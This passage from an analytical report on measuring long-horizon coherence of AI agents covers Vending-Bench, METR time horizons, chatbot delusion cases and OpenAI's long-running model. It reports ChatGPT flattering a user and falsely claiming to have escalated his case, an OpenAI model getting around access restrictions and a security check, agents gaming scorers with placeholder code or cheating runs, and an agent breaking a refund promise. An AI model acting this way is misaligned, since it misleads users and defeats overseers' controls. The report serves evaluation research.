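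An *attractor* is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. To look for attractors, the researchers converted each reply into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They subtracted the average embedding for each topic so that the remaining differences reflected how the models argued more than what they argued about. Then they compared the embeddings of the final replies.

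In self-play, the conversations started close together and moved towards different regions depending on the model. The pattern remained when both agents had the neutral role of "discussant", and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. This is reasonable evidence that models have characteristic ways of ending a long exchange.

The paper's main measure of separation between these regions is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and the researchers treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both models' replies, so the score can never be below 1, and two models with identical sets of replies would score exactly 2. Four of the eight models in the table score less than 2.

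The two models' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together in mixed play than in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68.0% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended 1.3% further apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, covering about 27% of the distance from its usual endpoint to its partner's, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at about 67%. Some of that movement may be chance, because if a model's self-play debate happens to end unusually far from the partner, its next debate will tend to end closer even if the partner has no influence.

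Scores from a model judge provide separate evidence that models influence each other. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did, and its partners did so more when paired with it than in self-play.

Dropping an assigned side in a debate may be a failure of coherence, though adopting a shared style is not. When copies of Nvidia's Nemotron model debated each other, they scored 0.84 out of 1 for agreement, although one was supposed to oppose the other. GPT models assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it over the debate. An evaluator can measure drift against the assigned role, but this standard is open to dispute because a debater who changes sides after hearing good arguments has arguably done well.

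Anthropic described a more extreme case in its May 2025 system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It had two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other, with open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then moved on to profuse thanks and poetry. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space to represent silence. Ko and Geiping apply the 90% figure to the whole progression, but Anthropic reports it only for the early discussion of consciousness and existence.

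The word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation in a sample of 200 conversations of 30 turns. Other averages are less informative. For example, a spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about 90% of the total.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they stopped before the spiritual exchanges and the silence. The tester's decision to continue to 30 turns therefore helped produce the later behaviour. Ordinary users would rarely see it because they would have left by then.

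Even in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, about 13% of the interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, Opus 4 began with a detailed criminal plan and ended with lines about a gateless gate. These tests also differed from the conversations without a task in their partners, prompts and lengths, so comparing the two can't show how much the task helped.

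Ko and Geiping mention amplification as one possible explanation, in which each copy responds with slightly more warmth than it has just received and the effect compounds over turns. A copy's reply is close to what the model would have written itself, so this may be a special case of how a model reacts to its own earlier text. Replacing one copy's thanks with plain acknowledgements partway through could test whether amplification is the cause.

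### Why going nowhere can look coherent

With no goal to check, a tester might measure whether each reply fits the one before it. A simple way is to average the similarity between neighbouring replies:

*L* = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₊₁)

Here *e*ₜ is the embedding of reply *t*, and the sum runs over the *n* − 1 neighbouring pairs. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for ones at right angles. Two copies of Claude that send the same emoji back and forth would score 1. The Lisbon session, which moves from hotels to museums to a budget, would score lower even though it accomplishes more.

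The measure also misses gradual drift. Suppose each reply's embedding is turned 10 degrees from the previous one, always in the same direction. Neighbouring replies have a similarity of 0.985, which looks excellent, but after nine steps the embedding is at right angles to the first. Comparing every reply with the opening message would reveal this, but it would also penalise a planning session for moving on from the opening request.

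Similarity can be good or bad, depending on what the tester wants. Szeider's software also compared an agent's notes from different cycles and warned the agent when their similarity rose above 70%, because high similarity was a sign of too little exploration in this setup. The warning rarely appeared within ten cycles.

A better measure would count changes in the work, such as decisions made, facts added or steps completed from the agent's earlier plan. The o3 run on ants would score well on this measure, and the exchange of emoji would score zero. But an agent that writes its own plan can make the steps trivially easy, so an evaluator also needs an outside standard for whether the work was worth doing.

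### A vending machine and a distant goal

One solution is to give the agent a single goal at the start and let it work alone. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a simulated vending machine. An agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders by email, sets prices, and sends a second agent to restock the machine and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines sales from price, weather, day of the week and the variety on offer.

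Each of these jobs is easy, so the difficulty comes from having to do them for months. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but can keep notes in three kinds of database. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score is its net worth: its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. The table shows results for four of the models, with five runs each, and for one person who played for five hours.

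| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of stock and average daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the business. It looked for a support team and sent an urgent email to an executive team, neither of which existed, and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued to leave its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

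A person could have stopped this early by pointing out that the delivery hadn't arrived yet. With no one to correct it, the agent based later actions on its false belief about the order, and each alarmed message stayed in the history it read next. Errors accumulating in the plan and the agent's reaction to its own text could both have contributed, but their effects can't be distinguished from the transcript. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between failures and when the history filled up, which is evidence against memory limits as the main cause.

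Other failures were less dramatic. The o3-mini agent spent long periods only waiting for the next day. Even in its most profitable run, Sonnet ordered new products when it could have restocked from storage.

### The current version and its scores

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version in which every run lasts one simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money balance at the end, averaged over five runs. The first version limited the number of messages instead, so runs covered different lengths of time, and o3-mini reached day 222 in one run while the person reached day 67. Fixing the length at a year makes scores easier to compare.

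A run of the benchmark lasts 2,000 turns, according to a slide from its maker, Andon Labs, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026). The other agent tests on the slide last 175 turns or fewer. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that GPT-5.2 ended with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017. TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 led the benchmark in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87. That is about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn in a year, a figure that does not come from a person playing.

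Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported nearly the same figure, but as the result of a contest between several agents. TechFeed lists that contest separately, with GPT-5.6 Sol first at about $7,400 and Opus 5 second at about $7,000. So the same model can rank first when it works alone and second when it competes with others.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares language model agents with a simple program that manages stock by fixed rules. The agents ran 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. Orders took three days to arrive, stock could expire, and every visit to a machine cost money. Four of the five recent models tested did worse than the program.

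A program that follows fixed rules can't lose track of an order or abandon a strategy, so it provides a baseline with no coherence problem. But a coherent agent can still do worse than this baseline if it makes poor business decisions. Only some of the problems that Shi and colleagues found in the agents' records are failures of coherence. The problems include plans the agents couldn't carry out, poor stock control, and failure to use feedback to improve their policies.

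### What five runs can establish

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average net worth of $2,218 in the first version combines two very different kinds of run. Backlund and Petersson report that the model increased its net worth in three of five runs. The other two must therefore have ended between $476, the lowest result, and the starting $500, so the three successful runs must have averaged about $3,370.

These figures also imply a standard deviation of at least about $1,570, which is what it would be if the three successful runs had ended with the same amount. At that minimum, the usual 95% interval for the mean would run from roughly $270 to $4,170, a range that includes the person's score and the average of every other model in the table. The interval is only a rough guide because the calculation assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which these results clearly don't have. Five runs are weak evidence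 that Sonnet was the best model, though it may well have been.

A few runs are even less informative about rare failures. If an agent breaks down in 20% of its runs, five runs have a 33% chance of containing no breakdown. Five clean runs are compatible, at the 95% level, with a breakdown rate as high as 45%. The lowest score also depends on the number of runs, since a model with five runs has five chances to do badly, while the person had only one.

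More runs would help, but five runs of the current version already use 300 to 500 million tokens. Getting more information from each run takes fewer tokens than adding runs. For example, Backlund and Petersson report when sales stopped, which was on average 82% of the way through Sonnet's runs and halfway through GPT-4o's. This can show that an agent fell idle early even when its final balance looks respectable, but it doesn't increase the number of independent runs.

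### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of long autonomous work is METR's *time horizon*, the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

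An agent needs some coherence to complete a task that takes a person a day, but METR's time horizon doesn't measure long-run coherence. Each task comes with a specification, METR scores the result at the end, and the next task starts from a fresh state. An agent never has to deal with the consequences of decisions it made in earlier tasks, notice that its notes are out of date, or decide what to do next when a job is finished.

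The horizon measures a task by the time a person would need, not by how long an agent can work unattended. The agent may be much faster or slower than the person. The person in Vending-Bench played for five hours, so the game would count as a task of about five hours, even though the agents needed up to 2,000 messages. A model with a 16-hour horizon could still be unable to run the vending machine for a year, because doing many small jobs in a continuing business requires different abilities from finishing one large job with a clear end.

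METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Too few tasks are at least that long, so the curve has to extend beyond most of the data. The estimate then depends heavily on the results on the longest tasks, and therefore on the definition of success.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task as intended. The estimate is higher if these runs count as successes rather than failures.

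The formula shows how such a large range can arise. If *β* is 1, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success on 41%, 82% and 94% of tasks that take a person 16 hours. These percentages are only illustrative, because *β* would differ between real fits. In this example, 12 more successes per hundred attempts, from 82% to 94%, nearly quadruple the horizon.

Only the lowest of the three estimates falls in the reliable range, below METR's 16-hour limit, but that would be the wrong reason to choose it. The right choice depends on how to count runs in which the model tricks the scoring program. Someone who wants to know what the model can do for an employer would count these runs as failures. Someone who wants to know what it could do if it tried properly might exclude them, because they don't show whether it could have done the task honestly.

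### Is the final result enough?

The owner of a vending machine might reasonably care only about the final balance. An agent can write a daily summary it never reads, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and still run a good business. Scoring each step could penalise unusual methods or mistakes that the agent later fixed with little loss. A balance is also hard to improve with polished prose, needs no model judge, and reflects each error by how much money it lost.

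Scoring a session by its final result works only if that result includes everything that matters. TechRadar describes an exchange in which a customer asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a refund on an expired chocolate bar. The agent agreed, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". Breaking the promise raised its score, even though it was clearly inconsistent.

Better conduct can also come with a lower score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour, and the balance alone would not have shown either change.

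A balance also doesn't always show whether the agent did its job. Sonnet sold nothing in at least one run of the original benchmark but still finished with at least $476, its lowest net worth in any run. GPT-4o sold an average of 258 units, apparently at a loss, and finished with an average of $335. Ranking these results by final net worth would place the agent that gave up above the one that kept trading. That may be right for an owner who could have lost less by leaving the machine empty, but it would be a poor measure of whether an agent can pursue a goal for months.

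A claim about coherence therefore requires checking the path, but an evaluator needn't grade thousands of messages to do so. They could decide in advance on a few events that should never happen, such as restocking from an order that hasn't arrived, promising a refund and not paying it, or leaving the machine empty while there is stock in storage. The simulator already tracks deliveries, payments and stock, so a program could detect most of these events and record the day each one happened. A person or a model would need to read the agents' emails only to find the promises.

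## Records from deployed systems

Logs and case reports come from sessions with real users, which last as long as those users want and in which mistakes can cost money or hurt people. In Vending-Bench, no real business suffers if an agent stops trading, and a tester can repeat the run as often as the budget allows. But nobody reran the deployed sessions with a different model or a shorter history, so researchers have nothing to compare them with. The log may not include the user's goal, and the sessions that reach researchers are rarely a representative sample.

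### Who stays and who leaves

Suppose an assistant has a 5% chance of going off track at each turn and never recovers. Once a session is off track, half of the remaining users give up at each turn. Of 1,000 sessions, about 358 will still be on track after 20 turns, 40 will be continuing off track, and 602 will have ended. A researcher who looks only at the continuing sessions will find about 90% of them on track at both turn 20 and turn 50. The assistant will seem steady, although only 36% of the original sessions stayed on track for 20 turns. The researcher can see the decline only by including the sessions that ended and recording when each one first went off track.

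The bias can also make an assistant look worse than it is. Users with easy tasks finish and leave, so the sessions that continue may contain harder work. A person whom a chatbot has drawn into a false belief may also keep talking because of that belief, which would make failed conversations more common among the long ones.

Another kind of selection occurs when users decide which conversations to make public. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations for which, according to Slashdot, users had created shareable links. People probably share conversations they find useful, funny or alarming, and few would share one because the assistant forgot a detail such as a hotel budget.

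### A million words with ChatGPT

The best-known record of a very long conversation is of one that harmed the user. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Brooks stopped believing these claims after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

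Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). He also read Brooks's emails with OpenAI's support staff and asked the company whether ChatGPT had the abilities it had claimed to have. He ran OpenAI's safety classifiers, which label messages automatically, on ChatGPT's replies.

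Some of the clearest evidence comes from the end of the episode. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked if that was true, it said yes and claimed it had also raised a flag manually. A few hours later it told him the conversation was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

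These replies were false but consistent with each other, so a judge looking only for contradictions between turns would have passed them. ChatGPT may have repeated the claim because it had already made it, but the transcript isn't enough to confirm this. A tester could check this by replacing the first false promise with an honest answer and then asking for the status again.

Futurism reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of the messages they scored as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness". These totals don't show drift, because ChatGPT might have flattered him just as much on the first day as in the third week. To show whether the flattery increased, Adler's method would have to produce a degradation curve. It would also need a baseline from ordinary long conversations, since the same classifiers might flag many harmless compliments.

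A transcript also doesn't record the model's input at each turn. Brooks's whole exchange with ChatGPT was too long even for a million-token context window. ChatGPT could also store memories of a user, and a support reply to Brooks explained how to change them. The software therefore selected the model's input at each turn, and a researcher who has only the messages can't reconstruct it.

Gemini, which helped Brooks recover, may have rejected the theory partly because it hadn't written any of the earlier replies. But it was also a different model, and Brooks may have described the theory to it differently. A fairer comparison would be to give the same claims to a new ChatGPT session.

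The Brooks case shows that a widely used chatbot could support a delusion for weeks with its safeguards in place, but a single case can't show how often this happens or how much the length of the conversation contributed. OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the model's responses to people in distress.

### Nineteen people's logs

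Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of similar cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be sentient.

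The median conversation was only 14 messages long, but the mean was about 82. The shorter half of the conversations had at most 14 messages each, so together they contained less than 9% of all messages. Percentages of messages in this study therefore mostly describe the long conversations, and a typical conversation may have looked quite different.

Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. The analysis compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations. If two messages are both at the halfway point, the one with more messages after it is in the longer conversation. The result therefore means roughly that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, and it doesn't establish that romance prolonged them. They acknowledge that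 such topics could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was several times more likely to do the same within the next three messages. It may have been responding to the user, but some conversations were romantic throughout and others were about physics, which would produce a strong association even if neither side influenced the other from turn to turn. Comparing the chatbot's replies before and after the first romantic message in each conversation would be more informative.

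The sample can't show how common any of this is. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so all 19 were certain to show them. They had no matched group of heavy users who came to no harm. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, now an old model.

The labels are also imperfect. In a check of 560 messages, they matched the majority verdict of human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers read all 133 messages that the model had labelled as violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. The labelling model received each message with only the three before it, which is enough to recognise a declaration of love but not a contradiction of something the chatbot wrote fifty turns earlier.

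### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

OpenAI can see far more conversations than outside researchers can. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), it acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

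OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem existed, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But OpenAI didn't report how often the safeguard failed or how the failure rate changed with conversation length, and it didn't separate the effect of length from that of the messages' content. A user in a long conversation may also have become more distressed or argued against the safeguard. Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell said that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course, according to Longreads's summary of the New York Times's report on Brooks.

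OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) claims that an update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. The Decoder reports that the share of acceptable responses to suicide-related messages rose from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI considered the new model more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

The 95% figure is the most direct response to the August admission, but its meaning depends on whether it counts replies or whole conversations. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being acceptable, ten difficult replies in a row would all be acceptable only 60% of the time. OpenAI also wrote the standard it measured itself against and used model judges for the safety tests it published with the update. A comparison by outside researchers on conversations of several lengths would be stronger evidence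 that the gap between short and long exchanges has closed.

In 2026, OpenAI described a different remedy, in which the model receives a summary of safety-relevant context. The company reported that safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a wrong reminder can do harm, as the experiment with outdated rules showed. OpenAI still calls recognising risk that emerges only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". It has also announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which could measure how its safeguards change as conversations get longer.

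### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Agents fail differently on long tasks, because no user is there for the model to agree with at each turn. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group of staff began using it, several kinds of unwanted behaviour appeared that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

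In one incident, the model was instructed to post its results only in an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to publish them. It spent about an hour getting around restrictions on outside access and then published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. In another incident, a security check blocked the model, which then got past it through steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

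The model was in one sense highly coherent, since it pursued a goal for a long time and through repeated setbacks, but it did not keep to the limits on how it could reach that goal. A test that measures only persistence would score it above the earlier models that stopped. A short test might give it the same score as those models, because no model reaches the fortieth attempt in a few minutes.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and reports that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. It published no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Forgetting can't explain every incident. In the security check incident, the model wrote openly that it was trying to get around the check, so better memory wouldn't have prevented it. Similarly, the model that recommended toxic flowers had remembered the cat.

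The company turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of approving them one at a time. If the actions seem likely to violate a user's constraint or cross a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if they judge it a false alarm.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But the same incidents had guided the safeguards' design, so the test is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. The reruns also didn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

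The number of pauses doesn't measure how often the model slips. Suppose one session in a thousand contains a serious violation, and the monitor pauses 90% of those sessions but also 1% of the harmless ones. It would then pause about 11 sessions in every thousand, about ten of them harmless. OpenAI says it has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt less often, so the number of pauses could fall even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

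### Porting Bun in eleven days

The most impressive favourable record comes from Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript that was written mostly in a language called Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He estimates that the job would have taken three experienced engineers about a year. The new version passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms before he merged it.

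Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has an interest in the project looking good. But some of the account is easy to check. Willison (2026) looked inside an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which is evidence that the new version is in everyday use.

The long project was split into many shorter sessions. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and together they wrote 690 million tokens. That is 690 times what fits in a million-token context window, so no copy could have read more than a small part of it. The project's continuity came from files. Before any translation began, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to map Zig onto Rust, and Claude wrote the result up as a guide. A second file recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Every later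 session could start from these files and the original code.

Corrections came from outside the session that had written the code. Two other copies of Claude checked each change for faults without seeing the reasoning behind it, so that reasoning couldn't influence them. The Rust compiler rejected invalid code and at one point listed about 16,000 errors, which became the next set of tasks. Bun's tests, which contain more than a million checks, could run on the new version unchanged because they are written in a different language from both the old version and the new one. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

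Sumner read the outputs for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, copies of Claude working in the same folder disrupted each other's files, so he prohibited the commands that caused this. Later he asked for everything to compile, and Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which met the request but didn't serve the purpose of the project. He told the reviewing copies to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

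In the two-state model, the slip rate may have been quite high, but the repair rate was also high. The port therefore shows what a model can achieve over 11 days with fast, reliable correction, but not how long Claude would have stayed on course alone.

That correction missed the 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a temporary number that Claude had put in the code, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value, but no later phase did. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from about 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. It is a small example of a plan losing a step between sessions, and the compiler, the reviewers and the tests did not catch it.

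Few tasks are as easy to check as the Bun port, because the old program defined the correct behaviour in detail. Brooks had no test that would fail when ChatGPT praised a worthless formula, and when he had doubts he asked ChatGPT itself. But the Bun port also used a model released about a year later, and used it for an entirely different purpose, so the two cases can't show how much of the difference was due to outside correction. Both cases are also known because they were publicised. Brooks's story spread because it went badly, and an engineer whose port had failed after a week would have had less reason to write about it.

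### Session length and interruptions

Developers can measure how long sessions last and how often users interrupt or correct an agent, using data from all of a product's users. This avoids relying on volunteers and famous cases, but it measures coherence only indirectly.

A longer session may mean that an agent can do more work without help, that it is stuck, or that the user is enjoying the conversation. During the Bun port, one slow search could freeze the computer's disk for minutes, which added time but no work. Elapsed time also isn't comparable with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a person would need for a task. Product changes can also affect session length. In 2025, OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, so shorter sessions after that date wouldn't necessarily mean that users' needs had changed.

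How often users interrupt an agent depends on how closely they watch it as well as how many mistakes it makes. Suppose one agent makes 10 errors in 100 steps, and its users, who check closely, stop it 8 times. Another makes 20 errors in 100 steps, but its users have come to trust it and stop it only 6 times. Users also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors, as when a user planning a weekend in Lisbon changes her mind about a museum.

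An interruption rate is best read as a measure of how much human guidance a session received. To estimate how often the model makes errors, a developer would need people to label a random sample of interruptions by cause. The developer would also need a count of the errors in a random sample of uninterrupted stretches, including the last few turns of abandoned sessions.
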